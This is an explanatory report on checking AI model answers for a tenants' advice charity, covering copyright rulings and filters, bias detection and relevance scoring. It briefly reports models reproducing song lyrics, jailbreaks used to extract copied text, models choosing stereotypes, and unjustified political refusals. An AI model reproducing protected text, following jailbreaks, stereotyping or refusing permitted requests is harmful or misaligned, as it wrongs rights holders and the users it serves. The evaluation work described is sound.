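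OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still open in August 2026. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court decided a second case, *GEMA v. Suno*, about an AI music generator, and again found copies both in the model and in the outputs. This time it also applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States, and rejected fair use. King (2026) reports for the legal news site JUVE Patent that the court distinguished *Bartz* because users there had not received copies of the books. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Suno's argument that compliance with the AI Act was enough, citing the Code's own warning.

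In the Suno case, the court considered whether infringing outputs were too rare to matter. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's lyrics, a title and a musical style, and repeated the same prompt until a close match appeared. This took 4 attempts for one song and 176 for another. One success in 176 is a rate of about 0.6%, which would be a good result for many output checks. But the court noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in a single month, so even that rate would have a significant effect on the market. If each visitor had tried one such prompt, the result would have been about 12,500 close copies. The low rate did help Suno defeat a claim that it had made the songs available on demand, since a user who may need 176 attempts can't get a song at a time of their choosing. But GEMA won on a broader right of communication to the public. Suno can appeal.

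European courts disagree on whether models contain copies of their training data. In November 2025 the English High Court found, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that an image generator's weights did not store copies of the training images. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal on 10 November 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons.

The Munich court expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify some of these questions in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Gemini, but it may not. On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the Court.

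Szpunar did address articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web to answer a question. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his view that reusing them can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that these include answers that let people skip the article and retrieval that gets past a paywall, but that facts remain free to use. If the Court agrees, a matching filter will be only a partial defence, because it can detect copied wording but not whether an answer has replaced a visit to the newspaper's website or whether the wrapper got past a paywall.

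### What Microsoft asks for in return for legal cover

The defendants in all these cases supply their own AI models. For a charity that rents a model, the more immediate question may be who would pay its lawyers. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its AI products generate. Customers of Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, must meet the conditions listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. If they ask Microsoft to take on a claim, they must prove that they met those conditions.

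Every such customer must instruct the model in the prompt not to infringe copyright. Such an instruction didn't shorten the longest copies in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but a customer that leaves it out loses its cover. The customer must also test its product for copied material, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report to give Microsoft if somebody makes a claim.

Further conditions depend on what the product is for. The table shows those for the filters that detect protected text and code.

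| Output | Setting that keeps the cover | If the filter flags a match late |
|---|---|---|
| Text from Azure OpenAI | Filter mode, which blocks matches | No cover for that text |
| Code from Azure OpenAI | Filter mode, or annotate mode if the customer follows any cited licence | Cover only if the customer follows the cited licence |
| Code from GitHub's products | "Block", or annotate mode if the customer follows any cited licence | No separate rule |

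For both text and code, Azure customers must also run a filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. Only annotating them is not enough, probably because a jailbreak can be used to extract copied text. Image generation and "all other use cases" have no additional conditions.

The text conditions apply to "journalistic content, writing assistance, or other open text generation scenarios". An assistant that answers tenants' questions from a set of guidance may not count as open text generation, but the charity would be safer to assume that it does. Otherwise, it would have to argue the point after a newspaper had complained.

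Late flags come from asynchronous filtering, which shows the user an answer while the filter is still checking it. Microsoft has excluded text flagged this way from coverage since 21 May 2024 and gives no reason. The likely reason is that the filter flags the copied text too late to keep it from the user. Late-flagged code can still be covered because a developer can still follow the licence, for example by crediting the author. A news article or song lyric usually has no public licence for a customer to follow.

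Read literally, this exclusion has the odd result that a customer loses cover for text the filter catches late but keeps it for text the filter misses altogether. This is because the conditions for cover concern the filter's settings, not how much it catches. A customer with the text filter in the right mode therefore seems to keep cover for a passage from a novel, even though none of the filter's four categories is for books. For such a customer, the filter may be more useful for meeting the contract's conditions than for detecting copied text.

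GitHub's rule is similarly unclear. A company that chooses "Block" has met the condition as written, but Copilot's coding agent still lets matching code through and puts a link in the log. A cautious company would follow the licences in the log anyway.

### Quotation and parody

Filters can also block lawful copying. In *From Upload to Output Filters?*, De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, made this objection to an earlier draft of the Code. She argued that copyright exceptions for parody, pastiche and criticism depend on how a person uses a text. A filter acts before that use, so it can't determine whether an exception applies. She compared the proposal to the upload filters that EU law brought to video and social media sites. Those at least check material that someone is about to publish, whereas most chatbot answers go to one person in private.

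The final Code partly answers this objection. The draft targeted "copyright infringing output that is identical or recognizably similar" to protected works. De Cock read this as treating any recognisable similarity as infringement, which could include a lawful parody. Measure 1.4 drops the words about similarity and covers only reproduction "in an infringing manner", so a provider that lets a fair quotation through has not broken its commitment. But whether a reproduction infringes is a legal question, and the software can still examine only the text. De Cock's argument about privacy looks weaker since *GEMA v. OpenAI*, because the Munich court treated ChatGPT's answers as infringing even though each went to a single user. If that ruling is upheld on appeal, providers in Germany will have a strong reason to block lyrics before users see them.

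A filter's settings can allow some lawful copying. A minimum match length lets short quotations through, and a parody that changes enough words won't match. These settings do little to help a critic who needs to quote a whole verse or a teacher who wants a long paragraph for class discussion. Annotation suits them better, because the wrapper shows the passage with its source and lets the user, who knows what it is for, decide whether to use it.

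Microsoft accepts annotation for code if the customer follows the licence, but not for text, where most quotation and parody occur. A magazine that wants its writing assistant to quote song lyrics in reviews can switch the text filter to annotate, but it would then have to defend itself against any copyright claim over the assistant's answers without Microsoft's help.

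## Checking for bias

The tenant's draft also says that tenants on benefits tend to leave damage behind. Anyone who reads that sentence can see the bias in it, and some software can detect it. But "bias" also refers to faults that nobody could find by reading a single answer.

### What a single answer can reveal

Hateful and stereotyping language is visible in the text, regardless of who asked the question. Flattering stereotypes are easier to miss. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models to choose a social group to fill the blank in each sentence. The models refused 8.7% of the prompts that linked a caste with a negative word such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive word such as "pure". When they answered, they almost always made the stereotyped choice.

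The charity can't rely on the generator to refuse stereotypes about poorer tenants either. In the same test, the models refused 13.6% of negative prompts about race but only 1.3% of those about social class.

Unequal treatment means that similar people get different answers for no good reason. Suppose the assistant tells Emily to use the free dispute service but tells Amina, who asked the same question, to try talking to her landlord again. Both answers are polite and defensible, so a check of Amina's answer alone would miss the unfairness. Dialect can have a similar effect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that the readability of several popular models' explanations changed when the same question was written in African American English. A simple explanation isn't a fault in itself, so this pattern also shows up only when answers are compared.

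A reader can see some political slant in a single answer, such as the opinion that rent control is a failed idea. But if the assistant will draft a letter to an MP in favour of rent control and declines to draft one against it, each response may look reasonable alone. Anthropic therefore measures slant with "Paired Prompts", comparing a model's answers to requests from opposing sides of the same topic.

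### Scoring the text with a trained classifier

IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of open models for checking prompts and answers, and social bias is one of its built-in categories. Each model is a language model that IBM trained further to act as a classifier. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe how the original version produces a score:

1. The wrapper puts the tenant's question, the draft answer and a definition of social bias into a fixed template.
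2. The template asks whether the answer is harmful under that definition and tells the model to reply "Yes" or "No".
3. The software takes the 20 most probable first tokens of the reply. It adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes", in capitals or not, and does the same for "no".
4. If the totals are Y and N, the probability of bias is Y / (Y + N). Totals of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give 0.75.
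5. The wrapper flags the draft if that probability is above its threshold, which was 0.5 in IBM's main tests.

The current version, dated April 2026 in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. Owners can write their own criteria in ordinary words, so the charity could add "The answer makes a general claim about tenants because of their income." The model can also score an answer's relevance.

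Its latest published score is an F1 of 0.79 across ten safety test sets, or 0.78 when it reasons first. The previous version scored 0.81 without reasoning. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, so it is high only when both are high. The test sets mix many kinds of harm, including violence and fraud, and the model card has no separate score for social bias, so the 0.79 is weak evidence about whether the model would catch the sentence on tenants and benefits.

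The 2024 version caught about 68% of harmful texts at a false alarm rate of 10%. If it did equally well on bias, and 100 of the charity's 10,000 answers were biased, it would raise about 68 true alarms and 990 false ones, for a precision of about 6%.

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested bias detectors in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*. They combined twelve English datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased, and held back nearly half for testing. They gave the prompted models a written policy and, in some runs, ten labelled examples similar to the text being checked. They also tested a small model, DeBERTa, which had been trained on texts from the same twelve datasets.

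| Detector | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time per text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), a safety classifier | 56% | 18% | 305 ms |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion), prompted | 85% | 53% | 545 ms |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion), prompted with ten examples | 95% | 56% | 591 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, trained for this task | 95% | 23% | 102 ms |

Llama Guard detected hate well, with an F1 of 0.90 on a set of hateful social media posts, but its F1 was zero on a set of sentences linking gender and occupation. The sentence about tenants on benefits contains no slur or threat, so it is closer to the texts that Llama Guard missed. An owner who relies on a general safety filter to catch bias may be checking for hate and very little else.

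DeBERTa's advantage would probably shrink on the charity's answers, which are very different from its training texts. The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. Even in this test, the best small models missed some kinds of bias far more often than others, with a gap of about 20 percentage points between the easiest and hardest groups. Bias about nationality and physical appearance was among the hardest to detect. Texts aimed at two characteristics at once, such as gender and race, were also difficult for the small models.

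### Judging the answer against a written rubric

A prompted verifier can apply a more detailed standard than a category name. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from a strongly worded liberal one through a neutral one to a strongly worded conservative one. The verifier, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five faults:

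- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's view, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** it repeats and amplifies the political stance in the question.
- **Personal political expression:** it presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** it emphasises one side when several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one.
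- **Political refusal:** it declines a political question without a valid reason.

The verifier lists the problems under each heading, scores them, and gives the whole answer a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI refined the instructions using reference answers written to demonstrate objectivity. Even those answers did not score zero, so an owner who used the rubric for an output check would have to decide how much bias to accept.

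The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than OpenAI's earlier models. All the models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias.

That figure includes answers about recipes and spreadsheets, so it gives little idea of how often political answers are slanted. Harrison (2025) reports a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. The two findings are compatible, because Hall's participants judged only political answers. But GPT-5 thinking was also grading its own answers and those of a closely related model, so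 it could have missed a slant that both models shared. OpenAI gives no figure for how often people agreed with GPT-5 thinking's grades.

Checking answers against a rubric would take the charity one extra model call per answer. The rubric could instruct the verifier to fail any answer that predicts a tenant's behaviour from income, nationality or disability, and include a few examples of passes and failures. The examples should include answers that mention a stereotype to reject it. In Majumdar and colleagues' data, a post complaining that "they think every black person is a criminal" counts as unbiased. The charity's assistant will need to write similar sentences when it explains discrimination by landlords.

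### Changing the name and generating again

To look for unequal treatment, the wrapper can create a counterfactual pair, two answers to prompts that differ only in a detail such as a name. For the deposit question, the prompts could be:

- "My name is Emily Clarke. My landlord won't return my £900 deposit. What should I do?"
- "My name is Amina Hussain. My landlord won't return my £900 deposit. What should I do?"

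The wrapper sends both prompts to the same generator with the same guidance passage. It compares the answers on points that matter to a tenant, such as whether each mentions the dispute service, gives the right deadline and explains what evidence to collect. A verifier can make the comparison, but model judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so the wrapper should run the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. This adds three calls, one to the generator and two to the verifier.

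One pair proves very little, because a generator can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it mentions the dispute service in 60% of its answers, whatever the tenant's name. In 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4), Emily's answer will mention the service and Amina's will not. The reverse will happen in another 24%, so nearly half of all pairs will differ on this point even though the generator treats both women the same.

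The solution is to collect many pairs and subtract the differences in one direction from those in the other. If the generator mentions the service to Emily with probability p and to Amina with probability q, the net difference is

p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

With equal treatment, the net difference is zero. If Emily hears about the service 70% of the time and Amina 50%, only Emily hears about it in 35% of pairs and only Amina in 15%, a net difference of 20 percentage points.

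*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, used this approach to test how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers. The researchers took the first messages of real conversations, including 1.1 million sorted into 66 common tasks, and generated answers for users with different names. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers told GPT-4o which answer went to which group, and it called nearly any difference harmful. It often did so again after they swapped the labels, contradicting itself. They solved much of the problem by hiding the labels and having GPT-4o work out which group would stereotypically get each answer.

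The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats for every model tested. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% when writing stories. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers by gender or race. The models tested are old, and a low average over all of ChatGPT's uses doesn't rule out a larger difference in housing advice.

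An owner can run a similar test with LangFair, a free software toolkit from the American healthcare company CVS Health. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (*LangFair*, 2025) designed it to test a model on the owner's own prompts. Using these prompts matters because a bias score depends heavily on the questions. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotyped choice in every decision question it answered, but in only 57% of sentence completions.

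*Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) sets out the framework behind LangFair and gives an example of the procedure. In the example, LangFair generates 25 answers to each prompt and scores them for toxicity and stereotypes. It also makes counterfactual prompts by swapping words from a list, then compares the resulting answers on measures such as how positive their tone is. If Amina's answer left out the dispute service but was equally friendly, a tone score wouldn't detect the omission, so the charity would need to add its own comparison.

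Testing the deposit question with one pair of names takes 100 calls: 50 to generate 25 answers for each name, and 50 to judge the 25 pairs in both orders. That is too few, because if the true rates are 70% and 50%, the standard error of the measured difference is about 14 percentage points, and a 20-point gap could easily be chance. Repeating the test with 100 different questions cuts the standard error to about 1.4 points and raises the total to 10,000 calls. The test should also use several names for each group, in case the generator treats "Emily" differently from other names in its group.

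Some differences between answers are fair. A tenant on benefits should sometimes get a different answer from a tenant with a high salary, because the first may qualify for legal help that the second does not. A name shouldn't change advice about a deposit, and the charity can keep the tenant's name out of the prompt, which is simpler than any check. It can't remove dialect this way, because the dialect is in the tenant's own words. Testing for dialect bias means rewriting whole questions, and somebody who knows the dialect should confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

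### How often model judges agree with people

Researchers measure agreement between model judges and people with correlation, kappa and accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Accuracy is the share of the model's verdicts that match a human reference.

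Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with the average ratings of a diverse group of online workers. Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on stereotypes in open-ended answers. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two judges with the majority view of four people on gender bias in model-written stories. In *BiasFreeBench* (2025), four graduate students each reviewed 100 verdicts on BBQ, a test whose questions have fixed answers.

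| What the judge assessed | Study | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---:|
| Gender stereotypes in pairs of answers | Eloundou and colleagues | correlation 0.86 |
| Asian and White names, same method | Eloundou and colleagues | correlation 0.75 |
| Black and White names, same method | Eloundou and colleagues | correlation 0.67 |
| Hispanic and White names, same method | Eloundou and colleagues | correlation 0.34 |
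| Stereotypes in open-ended answers | Kumar and colleagues | kappa 0.79 |
| Which character has higher status in a story | *From Individuals to Interactions* | accuracy 82–86% |
| Which character is the main one | *From Individuals to Interactions* | accuracy 69–70% |
| Bias in answers to fixed questions | *BiasFreeBench* | accuracy 100% |

Judges do best when the biased answer is known in advance, which is never the case for the charity's free-text advice. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, they also did better on gender than on race, though the gender result comes from only 50 pairs of answers. An owner who tested a judge only on gender would be too confident in its verdicts on ethnicity.

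Agreement with human ratings is also weaker on subtler differences between answers. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the correlation was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Helpfulness matters most for checking whether Amina's answer is worse than Emily's.

People also disagree about bias. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) found only moderate agreement, both among its human reviewers and between their majority view and the model judge. When the reviewers saw the judge's reasons, they accepted many of the verdicts they had first disagreed with. Some of those verdicts may have been right, but a fluent explanation can persuade people even when the verdict is wrong. *DyMT-ESB* does not count the second round as independent agreement.

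Judge models can also give more extreme scores than people do. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human scores followed the judge's general trend but were higher where the judge scored low and slightly lower where it scored high. So the charity should have people rate a sample of its own answers and use those ratings to choose its threshold.

### False alarms and shared prejudices

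A bias check can itself be biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the best-known case. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The classifiers had learned this from datasets in which human annotators labelled the dialect as toxic. Later research found that annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to label the dialect toxic and less likely to label anti-Black language toxic. Another study found that a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

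Newer research suggests the problem has continued. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English even when it never mentions race. Dialect's share of such a gap is hard to measure. For instance, *How AI Fails* (2025) assembled 10,000 tweets in each of two dialects, but the two sets may also differ in subject and tone.

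Counterfactual pairs avoid this difficulty by changing only the group a sentence names. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used 34 neutral pairs to test whether commercial moderation services scored the two versions differently. Across its tests, Amazon's service and Perspective API were the most consistent between groups, while Google's and Microsoft's were inconsistent, particularly on disabled and Jewish people.

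Most of this evidence concerns text written by people, but an output check examines text written by a model, usually in standard English. Dialect should therefore cause fewer false alarms, except when the answer quotes the user or the user asked for help writing in dialect. The names of groups are a bigger worry for the charity. If words for a minority appeared mostly in abusive posts in a classifier's training data, the classifier may treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse. It might then block a sound answer telling a disabled tenant about her rights.

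The judge can also make the opposite error and miss bias that it shares with the generator. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research finding that reward models, which score answers during a generator's training, often favour standard English over African American English. If a developer trains a generator with such a model and an owner picks a judge with the same preference, the judge may not flag a worse answer to a question in dialect. The charity can reduce this risk by showing the judge both answers with only the standard English version of the question, so that the judge can't tell which answer went to which tenant.

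Using a different model as the judge may not help. Eloundou and colleagues also tried judges from the Llama and Claude families, and these agreed with people no better overall. However, the largest Llama model did much better on Hispanic names, with a correlation of 0.69.

### Screening every answer or auditing a sample

Routine screening makes most sense for hateful and stereotyping language, because the fault is in the text and reading it may hurt the tenant. Only a check that runs before delivery can prevent that harm. A small classifier can run the check in about a tenth of a second.

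However, the fastest products may not check for bias. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, where some delay is acceptable. For stricter limits on delay or cost, it offers a 38-million-parameter model that detects hate, abuse and profanity. The sentence about tenants on benefits contains none of these, so the charity would need a larger model. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes a compromise, a version cut from 8 billion parameters to 5 billion that runs 1.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

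Auditing a sample offline is a much better way to detect unequal treatment than checking every answer live. Comparing one counterfactual pair for each of the charity's 10,000 answers would take 30,000 extra calls, delay every tenant and flag thousands of chance differences. The 10,000-call audit uses a third as many calls, delays nobody and can show whether the generator treats two groups differently. It can't correct answers tenants have already received, but it can give the charity a reason to change the prompt or the model. An audit also suits political slant, except for open statements of opinion, which a rubric can catch one answer at a time.

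The charity should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the guidance. It should also have people read some of the answers that passed its live screen, because any biased answers the screen missed will be among them.

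## Checking whether the answer addresses the question

The last fault in the tenant's draft is the advice on saving for a mortgage. That advice may well be accurate, original and fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants £900 back from a landlord.

### Relevance and truth

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines an answer as relevant if it directly addresses the question in an appropriate way. This definition leaves out accuracy but penalises answers that are incomplete or contain redundant information. IBM's definition for its Granite Guardian models requires only that the answer directly address the user's query, so missing or redundant information may lower the relevance score in one product but not in another.

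An answer to the tenant can be relevant and false, or true and irrelevant:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | "You have three months to apply to the free dispute service." | "You have six months to apply to the free dispute service." |
| Misses the question | "A larger deposit usually gets you a cheaper mortgage." | "No bank will lend to anyone who rents." |

A relevance check should pass both answers in the top row, including the one with the wrong deadline, which is the answer most likely to hurt the tenant. Finding that error requires a separate check against the guidance.

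*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a test at the telecoms company Orange that used a five-point scale, with 1 for an off-topic answer and 2 for a factually incorrect one. For the charity, the incorrect answer should probably score lower, because a tenant can see that mortgage advice is off topic but can't see that a deadline is wrong.

### Comparing the answer with the question

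The simplest method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that many wrappers already compute to search for guidance. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner* describes a check that works in three steps:

1. A small model turns the question into one embedding and the answer into another.
2. The software calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. It multiplies each number in the first list by the matching number in the second, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists: cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).
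3. The answer fails if the result is below a threshold, which is 0.5 in Protect AI's example.

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each list has a length of 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. On short texts, the scanner averaged between 36 and 161 milliseconds, depending on the machine.

Comparing embeddings measures whether two texts share a subject, which is a much weaker test than whether one answers the other. An answer that only repeated the question word for word would score a perfect 1. Protect AI's example of a failing answer is a fact about the Eiffel Tower in reply to a question about cells, but a current model is unlikely to stray that far from the question. The mortgage advice is harder to catch because it is also about housing, money and a "deposit", so its embedding may be quite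 close to that of the tenant's question.

### Working back from the answer to a question

Ragas, the free toolkit that Es and colleagues introduced, compares questions with questions instead. A model reads the answer and writes several questions that it would fit. The software then calculates the cosine similarity between each of these and the user's real question, and the average is the score:

relevance = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

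Ragas' *Response Relevancy* gives the reasoning behind this: if an answer addresses the question, someone who sees only the answer can probably reconstruct the question. The toolkit generates three questions by default. For the tenant's draft, with invented similarities, they might be:

| Question written from the draft | Similarity to the tenant's question |
|---|---:|
| How can I recover a deposit that my landlord won't return? | 0.92 |
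| How does the free deposit dispute service work? | 0.88 |
| How should I save for a mortgage? | 0.60 |

The mean is 0.80. Without the third question it would be 0.90, so the digression lowers the score, but the draft would still pass at a threshold of 0.7. If the model happens to write all three questions about the rental deposit, the digression has no effect on the score.

A score of 0.80 is hard to interpret. In Ragas' own example, a direct answer giving the exact date of the first Super Bowl, in response to a question about when it took place, scores only 0.917. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that some generated questions were wrong or only trivial paraphrases, but it mainly objected to treating a cosine as an absolute measure. The charity would need to see what its own good and bad answers typically score before it could interpret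 the number.

### Asking a classifier or a judge

A trained classifier judges the question and answer together. Padhi and colleagues included answer relevance among the risks that Granite Guardian detects, and the model checks for it as it does for social bias, by replying "yes" or "no" to a criterion. Mozilla.ai's guide to using the model from other software, *GraniteGuardian*, warns that criteria must describe a violation, because the software treats "yes" as a failure. If the charity wrote "The answer addresses the tenant's question" as its criterion, the check would reject answers that address the question and pass those that don't.

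The verifier can also be a general model with a prompt that explains what the charity means by relevance. For example, the prompt could ask it to list any paragraph the tenant could delete without losing help with the deposit. That instruction targets the mortgage advice, whereas a score for the whole answer averages the advice with the rest of the text.

### Amazon's relevance and grounding check

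Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check compares an answer with a labelled source and with the user's question, and returns one score for grounding and one for relevance. AWS limits the source to 100,000 characters, the question to 1,000 and the answer to 5,000. A tenant describing a dispute in detail could easily write more than 1,000 characters.

The owner sets a threshold for each score, from 0 to 0.99. AWS doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. The owner also chooses what happens when an answer scores below the threshold. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, "BLOCK" replaces the answer with a fixed message, while "NONE" lets it through and records the detection. Each score has its own setting, so the charity could block ungrounded answers and only log irrelevant ones.

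AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) applies both scores to answers about a list of bank fees, with thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance. The list gives a charge of 23.99% for late credit card payments but no transaction charge for credit cards. When the user asked for the credit card transaction charge, the answer was relevant but ungrounded, and the service blocked it. When the user asked about transaction charges on a checking account, the model gave the monthly fee, which was grounded, but the service blocked the answer as irrelevant.

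The relevance score has a large gap because it can't detect padding. The service divides an answer into chunks and treats the whole answer as relevant if any one chunk is relevant. The tenant's draft has a paragraph about the dispute service, which addresses the question, so the mortgage paragraph also passes, as would five more paragraphs on mortgages. The rule does make sense for detecting answers that never address the question.

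The grounding score may catch some of what the relevance score misses, because AWS treats any information that isn't in the source as ungrounded. If the charity's passage covers only tenancy disputes, the mortgage advice should lower the grounding score. But a search for "deposit" might also have retrieved the charity's page for first-time buyers. The mortgage advice would then be grounded, and the draft could pass both checks.

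The one-chunk rule also causes a problem when answers are streamed. The service can't mark an answer irrelevant while a relevant chunk might still arrive, so AWS warns that a user may receive an entire irrelevant answer before the service flags it.

Owners can choose between two versions of the check. The default, Classic, works in English, French and Spanish and doesn't support conversational assistants. It lowers the grounding score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so a sympathetic opening line could lower the score of the charity's answer. The Standard version supports conversation and reasoning. AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7 for those uses, and warns that the same answer can score differently in the two versions. If the charity later edits its settings without naming the Standard version, the service goes back to Classic.

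Once the wrapper labels a text as the question or the source, Bedrock's other filters skip it, including those for harmful content and prompt attacks. The charity's developers have to add a second label if they want both kinds of check. Otherwise, turning on the relevance check could stop the screening of tenants' messages.

### Good answers that score badly

Suppose a lodger asks the assistant about a deposit, and the charity's guidance covers only tenants. The best answer is to tell the lodger that the guidance doesn't cover lodgers and give the number of an advice line. Ragas-style scoring is likely to give this answer zero. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the method for the programming language R in *ragR*, explain that the scoring prompt treats "I don't know based on the provided context" as noncommittal and scores it zero. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* describes another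 version, which sets the score to zero only if the model marks the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. If the wrapper blocks answers with low scores, the lodger gets a fixed message and may never see the advice line's number.

Researchers who study refusals judge them by whether the question had an answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) counts a refusal as correct only if the question was unanswerable and the model gave the right type of reason. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also measures how often a model follows a justified refusal with a correct clarification. Both rely on an answer key, which a live check doesn't have, so the check must determine whether the retrieved passages contain an answer that the generator overlooked.

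Even an answer key can be wrong. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites a test item that was marked unanswerable even though 27 systems had retrieved relevant passages for it. It also cites participants' complaint that the scoring of "I don't know" answers penalised hedged answers that the source supported. Hedging is difficult to score because, as *MARO* (2026) points out, most tests treat refusal as all or nothing, while some responses decline to answer and then answer anyway. An example is "Our guidance doesn't cover lodgers, but tenants have three months to apply", which might help or mislead a lodger, depending on whether the same deadline applies.

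Clarifying questions raise a similar problem. If the assistant replies "Did your landlord register the deposit with a protection scheme?", the Ragas method has to generate a question that this reply would answer, and that question will probably have little in common with the tenant's. A verifier prompted to pass clarifying questions when the right advice depends on the tenant's answer can handle this better.

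A relevance score can also favour an answer that accepts a user's mistake. Suppose a tenant writes, "I have six months to apply, so can I wait until January?" A model given the answer "Yes, you can apply in January" might well generate the question "Can I apply in January?", which is close to the tenant's. It might generate "How long do tenants have to apply?" from the correct answer, "No, you have only three months". That question is further from the tenant's, so the harmful answer could get the higher score. The verifier's instructions should include a rule that correcting a false assumption counts as addressing the question.

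### Half an answer, and long conversations

Two-part questions can produce the opposite error, where an incomplete answer passes. Ragas gives the example of a user asking where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" should score low because the generated questions will all be about location. But a question about France's location still resembles the original, so the penalty may be small. Bedrock's one-chunk rule doesn't penalize a missing part, since the part that is present counts as relevant. A prompted verifier can list everything the user asked, then look for an answer to each item.

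In a long conversation, the latest message may mean little by itself. After getting advice about the dispute service, the tenant might write, "And if they ignore that?" Comparing the next answer with that message alone would be almost useless. The wrapper can use a model to rewrite the message as a complete question, such as "What can I do if my landlord ignores the dispute service's decision?", but this requires another call and could introduce another error. Alternatively, the wrapper could label the tenant's earlier messages as part of the question, since Bedrock combines all texts that have that label. But then an answer that only repeated the earlier advice might count as relevant.

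On 29 November 2026, Amazon announced a preview of two checks that use the earlier turns of a conversation, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). The checks are for prompt attacks and security threats, and neither measures relevance.

### How well relevance scores match people's ratings

Es and colleagues tested the Ragas score on 50 questions about recent events. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one, and two people chose the more relevant. The Ragas score matched their choice in 78% of pairs, where guessing would match in 50%. GPT-3.5 matched it in 52% when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when asked to choose the better answer. Newer models should do much better at direct judgement. The worse answers were incomplete rather than padded, so the test gives little evidence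 of how well these methods detect digressions.

Rehman and colleagues' more recent results appear better. They generated 90 answers from an anatomy textbook, a policy paper and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and two people rated each answer as fully, partly or not relevant. After conversion to the same scale, the automated scores matched the people's ratings for 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the document.

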